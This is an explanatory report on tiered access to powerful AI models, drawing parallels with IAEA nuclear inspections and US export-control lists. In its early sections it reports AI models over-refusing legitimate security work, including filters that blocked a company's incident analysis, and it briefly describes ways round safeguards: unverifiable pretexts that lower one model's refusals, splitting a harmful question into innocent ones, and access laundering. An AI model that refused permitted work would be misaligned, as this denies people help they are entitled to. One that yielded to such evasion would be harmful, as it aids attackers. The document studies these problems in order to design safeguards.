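# Graduated trust tiers for access to powerful AI models

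## What is a trust tier, and why not give everyone the same access?

A trust tier is a level of access to a powerful AI model, with its own entry checks, permissions and ongoing duties. Since 2026 AI companies have run programmes that sort customers into such tiers, most visibly for computer security, where the same answer can help a professional or a criminal equally well. Grading access by trust is older than AI. Nuclear inspectors adjust how closely they watch a state, and export-control officials move foreign companies between lists, partly based on how much each cooperates with checks.

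A dual-use request is harmless or harmful depending on who makes it and why. For example, a hospital's security tester and an extortionist could send an AI model the same request for a working exploit, which is code that uses a software flaw to break into the machine running the software. The tester wants to learn whether the exploit would work on the hospital's server, while the extortionist wants to break into that server and lock the patient records until somebody pays.

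*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tests how AI models handle 430 security tasks. It separates three things a user might ask for and illustrates them with a 2016 flaw in the programming language PHP. An analysis explains the error, a proof of concept crashes PHP to show that the flaw is real, and an exploit gives an outsider a command line on the server. The danger rises from the first to the last, but so does the value to the tester, because a hospital that has only seen a program crash does not yet know whether an intruder could reach its records.

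### What stands between the user and the model

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep their strongest models on computers they control. Customers open an account and use these hosted models through a website, an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets other software send requests automatically. The provider can answer, refuse or record each request, and can close the account. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out that a developer loses these controls over any copy of a model whose weights (the numbers that make it up) somebody has downloaded. Trust tiers therefore work only for hosted models.

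Model safeguards are the refusals, classifiers and monitoring that limit what an AI model will do for a user. A classifier here is a program that scans requests and answers for forbidden content. In arms control, "safeguards" means the measures the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to verify that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Those measures are meant to detect what a state has done with its material, while model safeguards are mostly meant to stop a user before harm occurs.

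In tests by Saebo and colleagues, 99.5% of the refusals from closed models came from the provider's filters, including automatic switches to a weaker model, rather than from the model declining in its own words. This matters for trust tiers because a provider can loosen an outer filter for one account without retraining the model.

### Why the text cannot settle who is asking

The tester could explain the purpose of the request, but the extortionist could give the same explanation, and the evidence suggests that models handle such claims badly. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, studied 2,390 prompts from a competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers, so every prompt had a legitimate purpose. The models, which date from 2024, refused 21.8% of the prompts that mentioned authorisation or a defensive role and 11.6% of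 the others. When the researchers removed those mentions but kept the tasks the same, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found a similar effect in four small open-weight models, which refused more often after an unverifiable claim of authority.

Newer models vary in how they respond to unsupported claims about why a user is asking. Saebo and colleagues gave five of them a stated context, such as a lab assignment or a penetration test (an authorised attempt to break in) for a client. Three barely changed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 still refused every risky request, but it helped with fewer safe ones, between 37.0% and 50.7% depending on the context, compared with 53.4% when no context was given. An honest user can therefore get less help by explaining their purpose. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, refusals of risky requests fell from 54.5% to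 as little as 20.8%, so a user who lies can get more help.

One response is to ignore the user's stated purpose. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) show that three leading models refused one request but complied with another that asked for the same actions and differed only in its opening words. They propose scoring the technical substance instead: how much of an attack the answer would perform, how much harm could follow, how much skill the answer supplies, how far it helps defence, and how often legitimate users make such requests. These scores would make refusals more consistent and are a sensible way to decide which requests deserve care, but they still give the tester and the extortionist the same verdict for the same request. Linder and colleagues accept that a request alone does not reliably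 reveal intent.

So a provider that treats all users alike has to set one limit for everyone, and that limit is currently often strict. Five of the seven closed models in *CyberDualEval* refused every risky request, but they also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. All five refused every proof of concept, including 157 that security experts had rated as low-risk. Those 157 make up 27% of the safe requests, which explains nearly all of the lower figure. The benchmark has no information about the user, so it has to count every exploit as risky, and its figures don't count refusing the hospital's tester as a mistake.

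Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, ran into the problem after an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of its infrastructure in July, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Its staff first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions with leading commercial models, but the models' filters blocked the work because it contained real attack commands. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines.

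Removing the filters for everybody would have helped both Hugging Face and the extortionist. But the extortionist can download an open-weight model too. The three such models that Saebo and colleagues tested rarely refused, and they completed 59% to 64% of the risky tasks on which the researchers could check success. This is a strong argument against gating anything that a downloadable model already does well, but a weaker one against gating what only the strongest hosted models can do.

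### Matching content to credentials

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) argues for a third option, in which the provider obtains facts about the user from outside the conversation. The paper describes two errors: over-refusal, which denies help to a legitimate user, and under-refusal, which gives help to a harmful one. Under-refusal is easy to exploit because an adversary can break a plainly harmful question into a series of innocent-looking ones. A model that would refuse to explain how to hide a virus from the immune system may well answer a textbook question about which features of viral surface proteins antibodies recognise. Making the model more resistant to trick prompts does not help here, because the textbook question is not a trick prompt.

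In Wybitul's scheme, the provider works with experts to divide a field into content categories and decide which credential, if any, each requires. In the paper's example from pathogen biology, basic knowledge stays open to all, protocols for the gene-editing method CRISPR require an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. When the model produces an answer, a classifier assigns it to a category and the system looks up whether the user holds the credential. If the classifier is confident and the credential is missing, the system refuses and tells the user which check would give them access. If the classifier is unsure, the system might answer and keep a more detailed log. Commercial services charge about two dollars for an identity check.

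The argument is strongest on over-refusal. A provider can limit credential checks to requests it would otherwise have refused, so no legitimate user loses access, and some gain it. Wybitul calls this a strict improvement, but that holds only if the checks keep out nearly all adversaries, which the paper assumes without testing. Reducing under-refusal has a drawback, because users would need credentials to ask questions that anyone can ask today.

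Wybitul estimates that even a crude system, which demanded verification for every question about pathogens, would add friction to only 0.85% of queries. For comparison, the paper cites an existing set of classifiers that wrongly refuse about 0.5%. The estimate comes from a million anonymised conversations on the free and Pro plans of Anthropic's Claude, which Anthropic had grouped by topic. Wybitul added up the topics whose labels contained fragments such as "virus", "immune", "patho" or "neuro". The same method gave 2.98% for all biology.

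The paper is too confident in treating 0.85% as an upper bound. Fragments like "neuro" inflate the count by matching work that has nothing to do with pathogens, but the count would also miss a question about a virus inside a topic labelled as homework help, and the data leave out companies that use the API. An average over all users also hides differences between them. For a working virologist, the share might be close to 100%. The figure does support the narrower claim that most users of a general chatbot would never notice the gate.

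Wybitul admits several limits. Some harmful knowledge may consist entirely of parts that harmless work also needs, classifiers will make mistakes, and some credentials may be too hard to get. Certificates that exist in only some countries would shut out legitimate researchers elsewhere, so Wybitul suggests approving them manually in the meantime. Tying real names to questions risks surveillance and leaks. The framework is a proposal without experimental support. It also leaves open whether some content should stay closed to everyone. *BioTIER* (2026), a set of tests for refusals in biology, recommends that models withhold one class of material even from verified scientists, with an exception only for researchers who check that it is gone from the training data.

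### Know your customer

The checks have a precedent in banking. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules, created to fight money laundering and terrorist financing, require a bank to establish a customer's identity, ownership and purpose. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes the practice in the United States, where a bank must form a "reasonable belief" that it knows who each customer is, and looks harder at risky ones, for instance by tracing who really owns a company. The paper suggests that AI developers could do the same for models with dual-use abilities, and could also read a user's past queries for signs of trouble.

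Banking also offers a close parallel to the broken-up virus question. When US banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, some customers split their payments to stay below the limit, and lawmakers made the splitting itself a crime. According to *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), an identity check adds a lasting penalty. If a provider revokes a known user's access, that user must get past the identity check again before trying again, while an anonymous user can just open a new account.

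Know-your-customer (KYC) checks are part of verification, which establishes who a party is and whether its stated purpose is true before it gets access. Inspection comes afterwards and checks what the party does with its access, on site or through records. For example, a provider may be able to confirm from a passport that someone testing a hospital's security is a real person, but it needs inspection to find out whether the tester's exploit went to the hospital's server or to somebody else's.

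### Three settings, and a list that can change

"More access" can mean at least three things. A tier may open a different model, perhaps one that the public cannot use. US policy of 2026 uses the term "trusted partner" for an organisation that receives a frontier model before its general release. A tier may instead keep the same model and change how strict its model safeguards are. With reduced refusals, for example, the safeguards block less of a vetted user's work in one field. Or a tier may determine which people inside an organisation get the access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which grades access for security work, uses all three. In Anthropic's business products, administrators assign the access to particular roles or workspaces. The three settings need not change together. A hospital could give all its staff the newest model with full model safeguards and reserve reduced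 refusals for two testers.

A scheme with several tiers may still be a fixed eligibility list, where a party qualifies by what it is and keeps the same place until somebody rewrites the list. Anthropic began with something close to this. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes how the company gave a small group of organisations access to its most capable model in April through Project Glasswing.

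In a graduated scheme, a party can be promoted to a tier with more access or demoted to one with less, depending on its conduct under inspection. Escalation means imposing a heavier consequence when a check is refused or left unresolved. Export control supplies examples of movement in both directions. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that buyers of advanced AI chips who have a strong compliance record might earn exemptions from licensing, provided they report every resale. A party can be demoted after failing an end-use check, which is an official's visit or inquiry to confirm that an exported item is with its stated user for its stated use. The US government keeps an Unverified List of foreign parties it could not vouch for in this way.

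A graduated scheme needs a record of how users behave. For a hosted model, this usually means data retention, in which the provider keeps prompts and outputs so that it can review misuse. Some customers insist on zero data retention to protect their own secrets, and a provider that agrees loses most of its ability to see how they use the model. A fixed list of approved users costs less to run and is more private, but it doesn't take into account what users do after they are added.

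### A ladder with four levels

A simplified ladder shows how the parts fit together.

| Level | Entry check | Permissions | Continuing duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Email address and means of payment | General models with full model safeguards; explanations of a flaw | The provider's ordinary usage rules |
| Identity verified | Government identity document matched to a live photograph | Reduced refusals for defensive work, such as a proof of concept | Data retention; no sharing of the account |
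| Organisation verified | Business registration, evidence of a security team, authority over the systems under test | Working exploits for those systems | A list of named users; records open to inspection |
| Specially approved | Individual review, possibly with a government | The strongest models and the fewest refusals, for work such as testing a power grid | Close inspection; prompt reports of incidents |

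These levels sort users, whereas Toh and Jain propose three tiers that first sort AI systems by capability and purpose, then set conditions for their users. A working scheme needs to sort both users and systems, because "organisation verified" means little until someone has decided which capabilities it unlocks.

On this ladder, the hospital's tester gets an exploit at the third level, through the hospital. The extortionist gets an explanation of the flaw at the first level, but to go further must provide a real identity or evade the identity check. One way to evade it is access laundering, in which an unapproved party uses a model through an approved party, a false identity or an intermediary, for example with a login stolen from the hospital. Diversion is the broader term for the use of granted goods, material or access by an unapproved party or for an unapproved purpose. It would cover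 a tester who uses the exploit on another company's server, or a customer who uses the model's answers without approval for distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

The entry checks are the least settled part. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a paper on giving cyber defenders privileged access to AI, left the guidelines for telling user tiers apart and the know-your-customer (KYC) criteria for each group to further research. Even the hospital is harder to check than it looks, because its tester may be a contractor with a dozen other clients. In that case, a check on the hospital reveals little about the person using the model.

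## How do nuclear inspectors come to trust a state, or stop trusting it?

When the IAEA inspects a country's nuclear programme, it knows exactly whom it is dealing with, because a state is much easier to identify than a contractor with a dozen clients. The IAEA has to find out how much nuclear material the country holds, what the country does with it, and whether the country has declared all of it.

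Almost every state belongs to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check all their nuclear material. The IAEA calls this work "verification", but most of it is inspection, because the state already has the material. Unlike in an AI company's programme, the main reward the IAEA offers for a good record is lighter routine inspection. Exporting countries decide whether a state may buy sensitive nuclear technology, and they consider what it has agreed with the IAEA.

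### Counting what a state declares

The first step is a comprehensive safeguards agreement. The state reports all its nuclear material, hands over the designs of its facilities and lets inspectors check both. Inspectors count fuel assemblies, weigh containers and take samples. Between visits they rely on cameras and seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. In 2025 the IAEA made nearly 3,000 field checks, ran nearly 1,400 cameras and examined more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

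The core of the method is bookkeeping. For each part of a plant and each period, inspectors work out:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

At a reactor, which handles whole fuel assemblies, the amount of nuclear material unaccounted for should be zero. A plant that handles powders and liquids never gets exactly zero, because every measurement has an error. If a plant processes eight tonnes of plutonium a year and its measurements are uncertain by 1%, 80 kilograms could go missing within the margin of error. Inspectors therefore watch these plants much more closely. Japan and the IAEA jointly run an on-site laboratory at the Rokkasho reprocessing plant, according to Japan's statement to the IAEA's Board (Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna, 2026, *IAEA6月理事会(議題5(c) 2025年保障措置実施報告(SIR))ステートメント*).

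The IAEA uses two measures to define how much missing material matters and how quickly inspectors should notice. A significant quantity is the approximate amount from which a state could make a nuclear bomb, allowing for losses during manufacturing. A timeliness goal is the longest time that should pass before inspectors detect the diversion of that amount, based roughly on how long a state would need to turn the material into bomb parts.

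| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Fresh highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium inside spent fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

The Bushehr power plant in Iran shows how these goals determine the timing of inspections. Its reactor runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5%, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The fresh fuel needs a check only once a year. But a reactor turns some of its uranium into plutonium, and a large power reactor makes roughly 200 kilograms of it a year, or about 25 significant quantities. The spent fuel contains this plutonium and has a three-month goal, so it determines how often inspectors visit. Inspectors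 visited Bushehr on 1–3 June 2026, as part of what the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) describes as regular quarterly work, and again on 12–15 September.

### Iraq and the limits of a clean record

Iraq's comprehensive safeguards agreement came into force in 1972. For years inspectors visited its declared reactors and fuel at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the material in the places listed in the records. Meanwhile Iraq was trying to enrich uranium for a bomb in buildings it had not declared, some of them at Tuwaitha. Routine inspections covered agreed points in declared facilities, so inspectors had no reason and little right to enter the other buildings.

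The programme came to light only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers. That July the IAEA's 35-state Board of Governors found Iraq in breach of its agreement. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq had also begun a crash effort to extract highly enriched uranium from its declared reactor fuel before inspectors could notice, but the war stopped it.

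Iraq's clean record was accurate about the material Iraq had declared, but governments had read it as evidence about the whole country. A long history of passed checks supports trust only in the places and activities that the checks cover.

### South Africa opens its books

South Africa posed the opposite problem, because it had built nuclear weapons and wanted others to believe it had given them up. It dismantled them before joining the NPT in July 1991, and signed a comprehensive safeguards agreement that September. At first it declared its nuclear material without mentioning the weapons. In March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk announced that the country had built six bombs and taken them apart.

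The IAEA then had to establish that South Africa had kept nothing back, which required a history of production as well as a count of current stocks. South Africa let inspectors visit sites they asked to see, interview former staff and study years of operating records from the plant that had made the uranium for its bombs. An early calculation suggested that some uranium-235 was missing, but inspectors reconstructed the plant's output from its records and found that the figures could be reconciled. In September 1993 the IAEA reported no sign that the declared inventory was incomplete.

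South Africa's openness made its claim to have disarmed credible, even though officials had destroyed most of the weapon design documents before the announcement. The production records mattered more than those documents because they showed how much uranium could exist. But South Africa had already decided to disarm, so it had little to lose by disclosing what it had done. Its case shows how a state with nothing left to hide can prove it, but is less helpful for winning over a state that still wants to keep its options open.

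### The Additional Protocol and the broader conclusion

Declarations by Iraq, South Africa and North Korea did not match what inspectors found. This led the IAEA to adopt the model for an Additional Protocol in 1997, according to a tutorial by NTI, a US non-profit that works on nuclear risks. The protocol is a second agreement that states can choose to sign. A state that signs also reports uranium mines, research that involves no nuclear material, every building on a nuclear site, and factories that make equipment such as centrifuge parts.

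The protocol also lets inspectors visit places outside their routine inspections, which is called complementary access. They usually give 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for a building on a site where they are already working. They can wipe surfaces for traces of uranium or plutonium that remain after a state has removed the material. The state may hide trade secrets from view, provided it still gives inspectors a way to answer their question.

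With both agreements in force, the IAEA can look for signs that the state has diverted declared material or has undeclared material or activities. If it finds neither, it can draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the state remains in peaceful use. This is a judgement based on the absence of warning signs, and the IAEA renews it every year. Japan's protocol came into force in December 1999, and the IAEA first drew the broader conclusion for 2003 and has renewed it every year since.

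A promoted state can then move to what the IAEA calls "integrated safeguards", a lighter routine with longer target times for detecting diverted material, fewer scheduled visits and more random ones. In 2024 it applied to 71 of the 75 states with a broader conclusion, according to JAEA, Japan's nuclear research agency. The routine relies on the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors look for undeclared stocks, so they can visit declared stocks less often.

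The newest figures come from the IAEA's Safeguards Statement for 2025, published in June 2026, which Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (2026) summarises in *国際原子力機関（ＩＡＥＡ）による「２０２５年版保障措置声明」の公表*.

| Agreements in force | States | The IAEA's conclusion for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol | 75 | All nuclear material stayed in peaceful use |
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol | 63 | Declared material stayed in peaceful use; the search for undeclared material continues |
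| Comprehensive agreement only | 32 | Declared material stayed in peaceful use |
| Comprehensive agreement only (Iran) | 1 | As above for sites the June 2025 attacks did not affect; no conclusion for material at some attacked sites |
| Comprehensive agreement only, with an old exemption for small holdings | 11 | None |
| Voluntary agreement and Additional Protocol (the five nuclear-weapon states in the NPT) | 5 | Material under inspection at selected sites stayed in peaceful use or left inspection under the agreed rules |
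| Older agreement for particular items (India, Israel and Pakistan) | 3 | Items under inspection stayed in peaceful use |
| NPT member with no agreement | 3 | None |

These figures exclude North Korea, where the IAEA does no inspections. The number of states with the broader conclusion was also 75 for 2024. The IAEA announced that Morocco received it for the first time that year.

### Do state-level approaches treat states unequally?

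Iraq also changed how the IAEA plans its inspections. Inspectors used to apply much the same checklist to every facility of a given type, but they now increasingly follow a plan for the country as a whole, called a state-level approach. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes the current method.

A group of IAEA staff first maps the paths by which the state could obtain material for a bomb. For example, the state might divert fuel from a declared reactor to a secret plant, or use a declared enrichment plant to make bomb-grade uranium. The group estimates how long each path would take and sorts the paths into near term (two years or less), medium term (two to five years) and long term (five years or more). Short paths and those with the most sensitive material get higher detection goals. The group then chooses the inspections,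 cameras and analysis needed to meet these goals, and how often to use them. Senior managers and a committee review the plan.

Russia and several other states have objected since about 2012 to state-level approaches, in which inspectors judge each country separately. They feared that political opinion and foreign intelligence would determine how closely inspectors looked. Two states with the same agreement and similar facilities could then face different burdens because one had powerful allies.

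The IAEA replies that it can "differentiate between States without discrimination". It bases the goals on a state's technical capabilities, its agreements and the kind of conclusion the IAEA has reached about it. Experts from 13 countries, including Russia, and from the European Commission helped define a model secret plant with standard processing times to make the estimates consistent. By mid-2025 the IAEA had used the revised method for 45 states. For almost all of them, the expected number of yearly field checks stayed the same or fell.

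This method answers the charge of arbitrariness better than the charge of inequality. A state that can enrich uranium will face more inspection than one that can't, even if both behave perfectly. This is defensible because the first state could make a bomb much sooner. But all 45 states already had the broader conclusion, so the IAEA has yet to try the method on the hardest cases. The IAEA also keeps the individual plans confidential, so outsiders can't easily check whether it treats similar states alike.

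The larger inequality is in the agreements themselves. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states choose which civilian facilities to offer for inspection, and better inspection planning cannot change that.

### How a state loses trust

A state can lose a favourable conclusion without doing anything wrong. Ukraine cooperates with inspectors, but the IAEA again could not draw the broader conclusion for it in 2025 because conditions outside Ukraine's control kept inspectors from some of its declared material. The EU diplomatic service's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) notes that inspectors found no sign of a proliferation concern there.

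The 11 states that still have the original exemption for small holdings have a different problem. The exemption suspends both their duty to send a first report on all their material and the IAEA's right to check it. The Board introduced a stricter version in 2005, and the IAEA says it can no longer draw a conclusion about states that kept the old one. In both cases, the IAEA treats a failure to check differently from evidence of misconduct, and any scheme for demotion needs to do the same.

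When inspectors suspect something, they start with letters and meetings. They ask the state to explain a trace of uranium, for example, and compare the answer with samples and records. If the explanation is inadequate, the IAEA can request a special inspection, which may extend beyond the places that routine inspectors visit. Inspectors still can't enter without the state's agreement, even if the IAEA's Board declares access "essential and urgent".

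The IAEA has very rarely used its power to carry out special inspections. It did so in Romania in 1992, at the new government's request. In February 1993 it asked to see two sites in North Korea, after samples suggested that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the NPT. In April the IAEA's Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council. North Korea suspended its withdrawal that year, but left the treaty in 2003 and tested its first bomb in 2006.

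A finding of non-compliance is a formal decision by the Board that the state has broken its agreement. The Board's member governments vote on it, using evidence from the inspectors. The Board can then demand a remedy, cut off technical help and report the state to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

### Iran to the end of 2026

Iran's comprehensive agreement has been in force since 1974. In 2002 an exile group exposed two sites that Iran had not told the IAEA about. Under pressure, Iran signed an Additional Protocol in December 2003 and applied it voluntarily without ratifying it. Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2006, the month the IAEA's Board reported the country to the Security Council.

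Iran began applying the protocol again in January 2016 under a 2015 deal with six world powers, which restored the inspectors' extra access. Security Council resolution 2231 (reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026) tied relief from sanctions to an IAEA report on Iran's compliance and called for another report if the IAEA reached the broader conclusion. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the protocol. It also stopped giving early notice of new nuclear facilities, which the IAEA says it had no right to do.

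A separate inquiry, begun in 2018, concerned uranium traces at places Iran had never declared. The Board censured Iran in June 2024 by 20 votes to 2, with 12 abstentions, as USIP's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran* (2024) records. In May 2025 the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) concluded that Iran still had no technically credible explanation for material and activities at three locations. The IAEA linked these to a secret programme that lasted until the early 2000s. On 12 June the Board found Iran in non-compliance. It held off reporting this to the Security Council to give Iran time to change course, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026).

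Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety. In July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation, but in September it agreed with the IAEA in Cairo on steps for resuming inspections. The same month, Britain, France and Germany used a clause of the 2015 deal to restore earlier UN sanctions. The IAEA (2025) reported that inspectors were back at many of the undamaged sites by 19 November. The Board passed a resolution on 20 November asking for details of Iran's uranium, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement that day.

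On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and inspections stopped. Inspectors have since returned only to Bushehr. In June the IAEA Board told Iran to declare its remaining enriched uranium and let inspectors check it, by a vote of 21 to 3 with 10 abstentions, according to Newsday. On 9 September it voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, Reuters). Russia and China voted against reporting Iran, and either can veto action by the Council.

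Before the first attacks, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%. If all of it were enriched to 60%, it would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, a little over 10 times the significant quantity of 25 kilograms. Murphy therefore describes the stock as enough for 10 bombs if Iran enriched it further. Inspectors should check such material every month, but by November 2026 they had not seen it for 17 months.

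The IAEA describes this as a loss of "continuity of knowledge", meaning that inspectors no longer have an unbroken chain of measurements, seals and camera records for the material. To restore it, they would have to find the uranium, measure it again and account for any difference. Old camera records or a new declaration would not be enough. The IAEA also still doesn't know exactly where one plant near Isfahan is, or whether it holds nuclear material. Iran disclosed the plant in June 2025, and inspectors were due there on the day the bombing began.

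Iran argues that its attackers caused the breakdown. Its ambassador said that blaming Iran reverses cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster. Iran also told the IAEA that talks on inspections could not proceed under American threats, and asked the agency to protect confidential information after the United States offered up to $20 million for details of the nuclear programme. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that in November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". They pointed out that the IAEA sees no technical obstacle to a visit.

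Iran's argument is strong for the period after the bombing, because a state that expects more attacks has reason to fear that a list of its surviving uranium could be used to choose targets. But the argument doesn't explain the unanswered questions, which are years older than the attacks, and the IAEA maintains that a state can't suspend its comprehensive safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

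Iran's record also shows that a state can trade access for concessions. Iran offered extra inspections when it wanted to avoid referral to the UN Security Council or gain relief from sanctions, and withdrew them when the other side's pressure continued or its promises lapsed. The IAEA controlled neither the sanctions nor military strikes, so it could not promise Iran that cooperation would be rewarded.

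Escalation was also slow. Seven years passed between the start of the inquiry and the finding of non-compliance, and another 15 months before the referral. Iran can still respond by leaving the NPT, as North Korea did. In September, lawmakers submitted a bill to withdraw, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). On 23 November, a committee chair said that parliament was ready to pass it urgently, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Парламент Ирана готов в экстренном порядке принять закон о выходе из договора* (2026).

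### What does not carry over to AI

Iran couldn't escape its inspection record by leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It would have to give three months' notice, and everyone would still know what inspectors had last found there. A company that loses access to an AI model can register under a new name, so the threat of a bad record is much weaker coming from an AI provider than from the IAEA.

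Uranium can also be weighed, so if a state moves ten kilograms out of a store, a careful count will find the gap. An exploit written by an AI model remains in the tester's files after somebody copies it, so there is no missing quantity to look for. The nearest counterpart to an inspector's count is the provider's log of prompts and outputs, which can show that the model wrote the exploit but not how many people now have it.

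## How do export-control checks move companies between lists?

American export officials' problem is more like an AI provider's than the IAEA's, because they check companies, which can move, change owners or exist only on paper. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of goods that have both civilian and military uses. Exporters need a licence to send some of these goods to some destinations. They can ship others under a licence exception, a standing permission for certain goods, buyers or purposes.

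A foreign buyer can hold one of four positions in this system.

| Position | How a company gets there | What happens to its purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Validated End-User | It applies, US agencies review it, and it agrees to visits | Named goods can go to named sites without individual licences |
| Ordinary buyer | By default | Some goods need a licence; licence exceptions are available |
| Unverified List | BIS could not confirm that it is legitimate and reliable | No licence exceptions; written promises before other shipments |
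| Entity List | US agencies decide that it acts against US interests, or is at significant risk of doing so | Suppliers need a licence for the goods named in its entry, often with refusal as the stated policy |

### A check on one buyer

WuXi Biologics, a Chinese company that makes biological drugs for other firms, moved down this table and back up in 2022. It bought American filters and controllers for its bioreactors, the tanks where it grows cells. The United States controls some of this equipment because it could also help a state produce biological weapons.

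The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which covers Russia and Belarus, describes how an end-use check works. Specialists search shipping records, licence files and intelligence reports for risky goods, buyers or destinations. They can order a pre-licence check before the goods leave, to find out whether the buyer is genuine. After the goods arrive, they can order a post-shipment verification, in which an officer asks to see the goods and checks that the buyer is using them as agreed.

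BIS tells the foreign government, the company or both that a check is coming. An export control officer, usually based at a US embassy, then visits the buyer and recommends one of three ratings, and a BIS supervisor makes the final decision. A favourable rating ends the matter. An unfavourable rating means the officer found signs of a violation, such as goods that went to another user. BIS then puts the company on an internal watch list and opens a lead for its investigators.

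An unverified rating means the officer could not finish the check. The company goes on the watch list, and the specialist nominates it for the public Unverified List. Like the IAEA, BIS therefore has separate categories for an unfinished check and for evidence of misconduct.

In February 2022, BIS put WuXi Biologics' companies in Wuxi and Shanghai on the Unverified List, along with about 30 other Chinese organisations, because US officials had been unable to visit its plants during the pandemic. WuXi's shares lost more than a fifth of their value that day.

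### What the Unverified List costs, and how to leave it

A listed company can still buy American goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022) sets out the direct effects of listing. Suppliers can no longer use licence exceptions, so they must apply for a licence wherever they had relied on an exception. In 2025 the Bureau took 62 days on average to process an application. For goods that need no licence, the supplier must first get a signed statement from the company, which includes a promise to cooperate with end-use checks. The supplier must also file an electronic record of every physical shipment, however small.

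To get off the list, a company must apply to BIS and show that it is legitimate and reliable. One senior enforcement official decides whether to remove it. BIS estimates that the paperwork takes 15 hours, but arranging the visit is much harder. A company in China depends on the Ministry of Commerce to let the officer come. ArentFox Schiff's *US Drops New Export Controls* (2022) describes this difficulty as familiar to many companies there.

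American officials eventually visited WuXi's plant in Wuxi. BIS removed the Wuxi company from the list on 7 October 2022, along with eight other Chinese organisations, including the Anhui Institute of Metrology and Wuxi Turbine Blade. It removed the Shanghai company in December.

BIS can put a company on the Unverified List for very different reasons. It may be unable to find the company at its stated address, a foreign government may ignore a request for a visit, or the buyer may be unable to show the officer the goods. Missing goods are much more suspicious than an ignored request, but BIS can use the list for both when it lacks the evidence for a heavier restriction. A supplier cannot tell from the list which of these happened.

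### The two 60-day periods

On the day BIS removed WuXi's plant, it added 31 Chinese organisations to the Unverified List, including ShanghaiTech University and Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's largest maker of flash memory chips. BIS also announced a timetable for companies whose governments block checks.

Matthew Axelrod, then head of export enforcement, set out the timetable in a memorandum summarised by the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter (2022). If the host government's inaction still prevents a check 60 days after BIS requests it, BIS adds the company to the Unverified List and a second 60-day period begins. If the government still does not cooperate by the end of that period, BIS starts the process of adding the company to the Entity List. For companies that were already on the Unverified List, the second period started on 7 October, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Announces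 Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*, so it ended on 6 December.

Escalation can therefore begin about four months after the first request. By comparison, the IAEA began an inquiry into uranium traces at undeclared Iranian sites in 2018, and it led to a Security Council referral only in September 2026.

A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decides whether to take the last step and put a company on the Entity List. It adds a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one, so a single department can block a removal.

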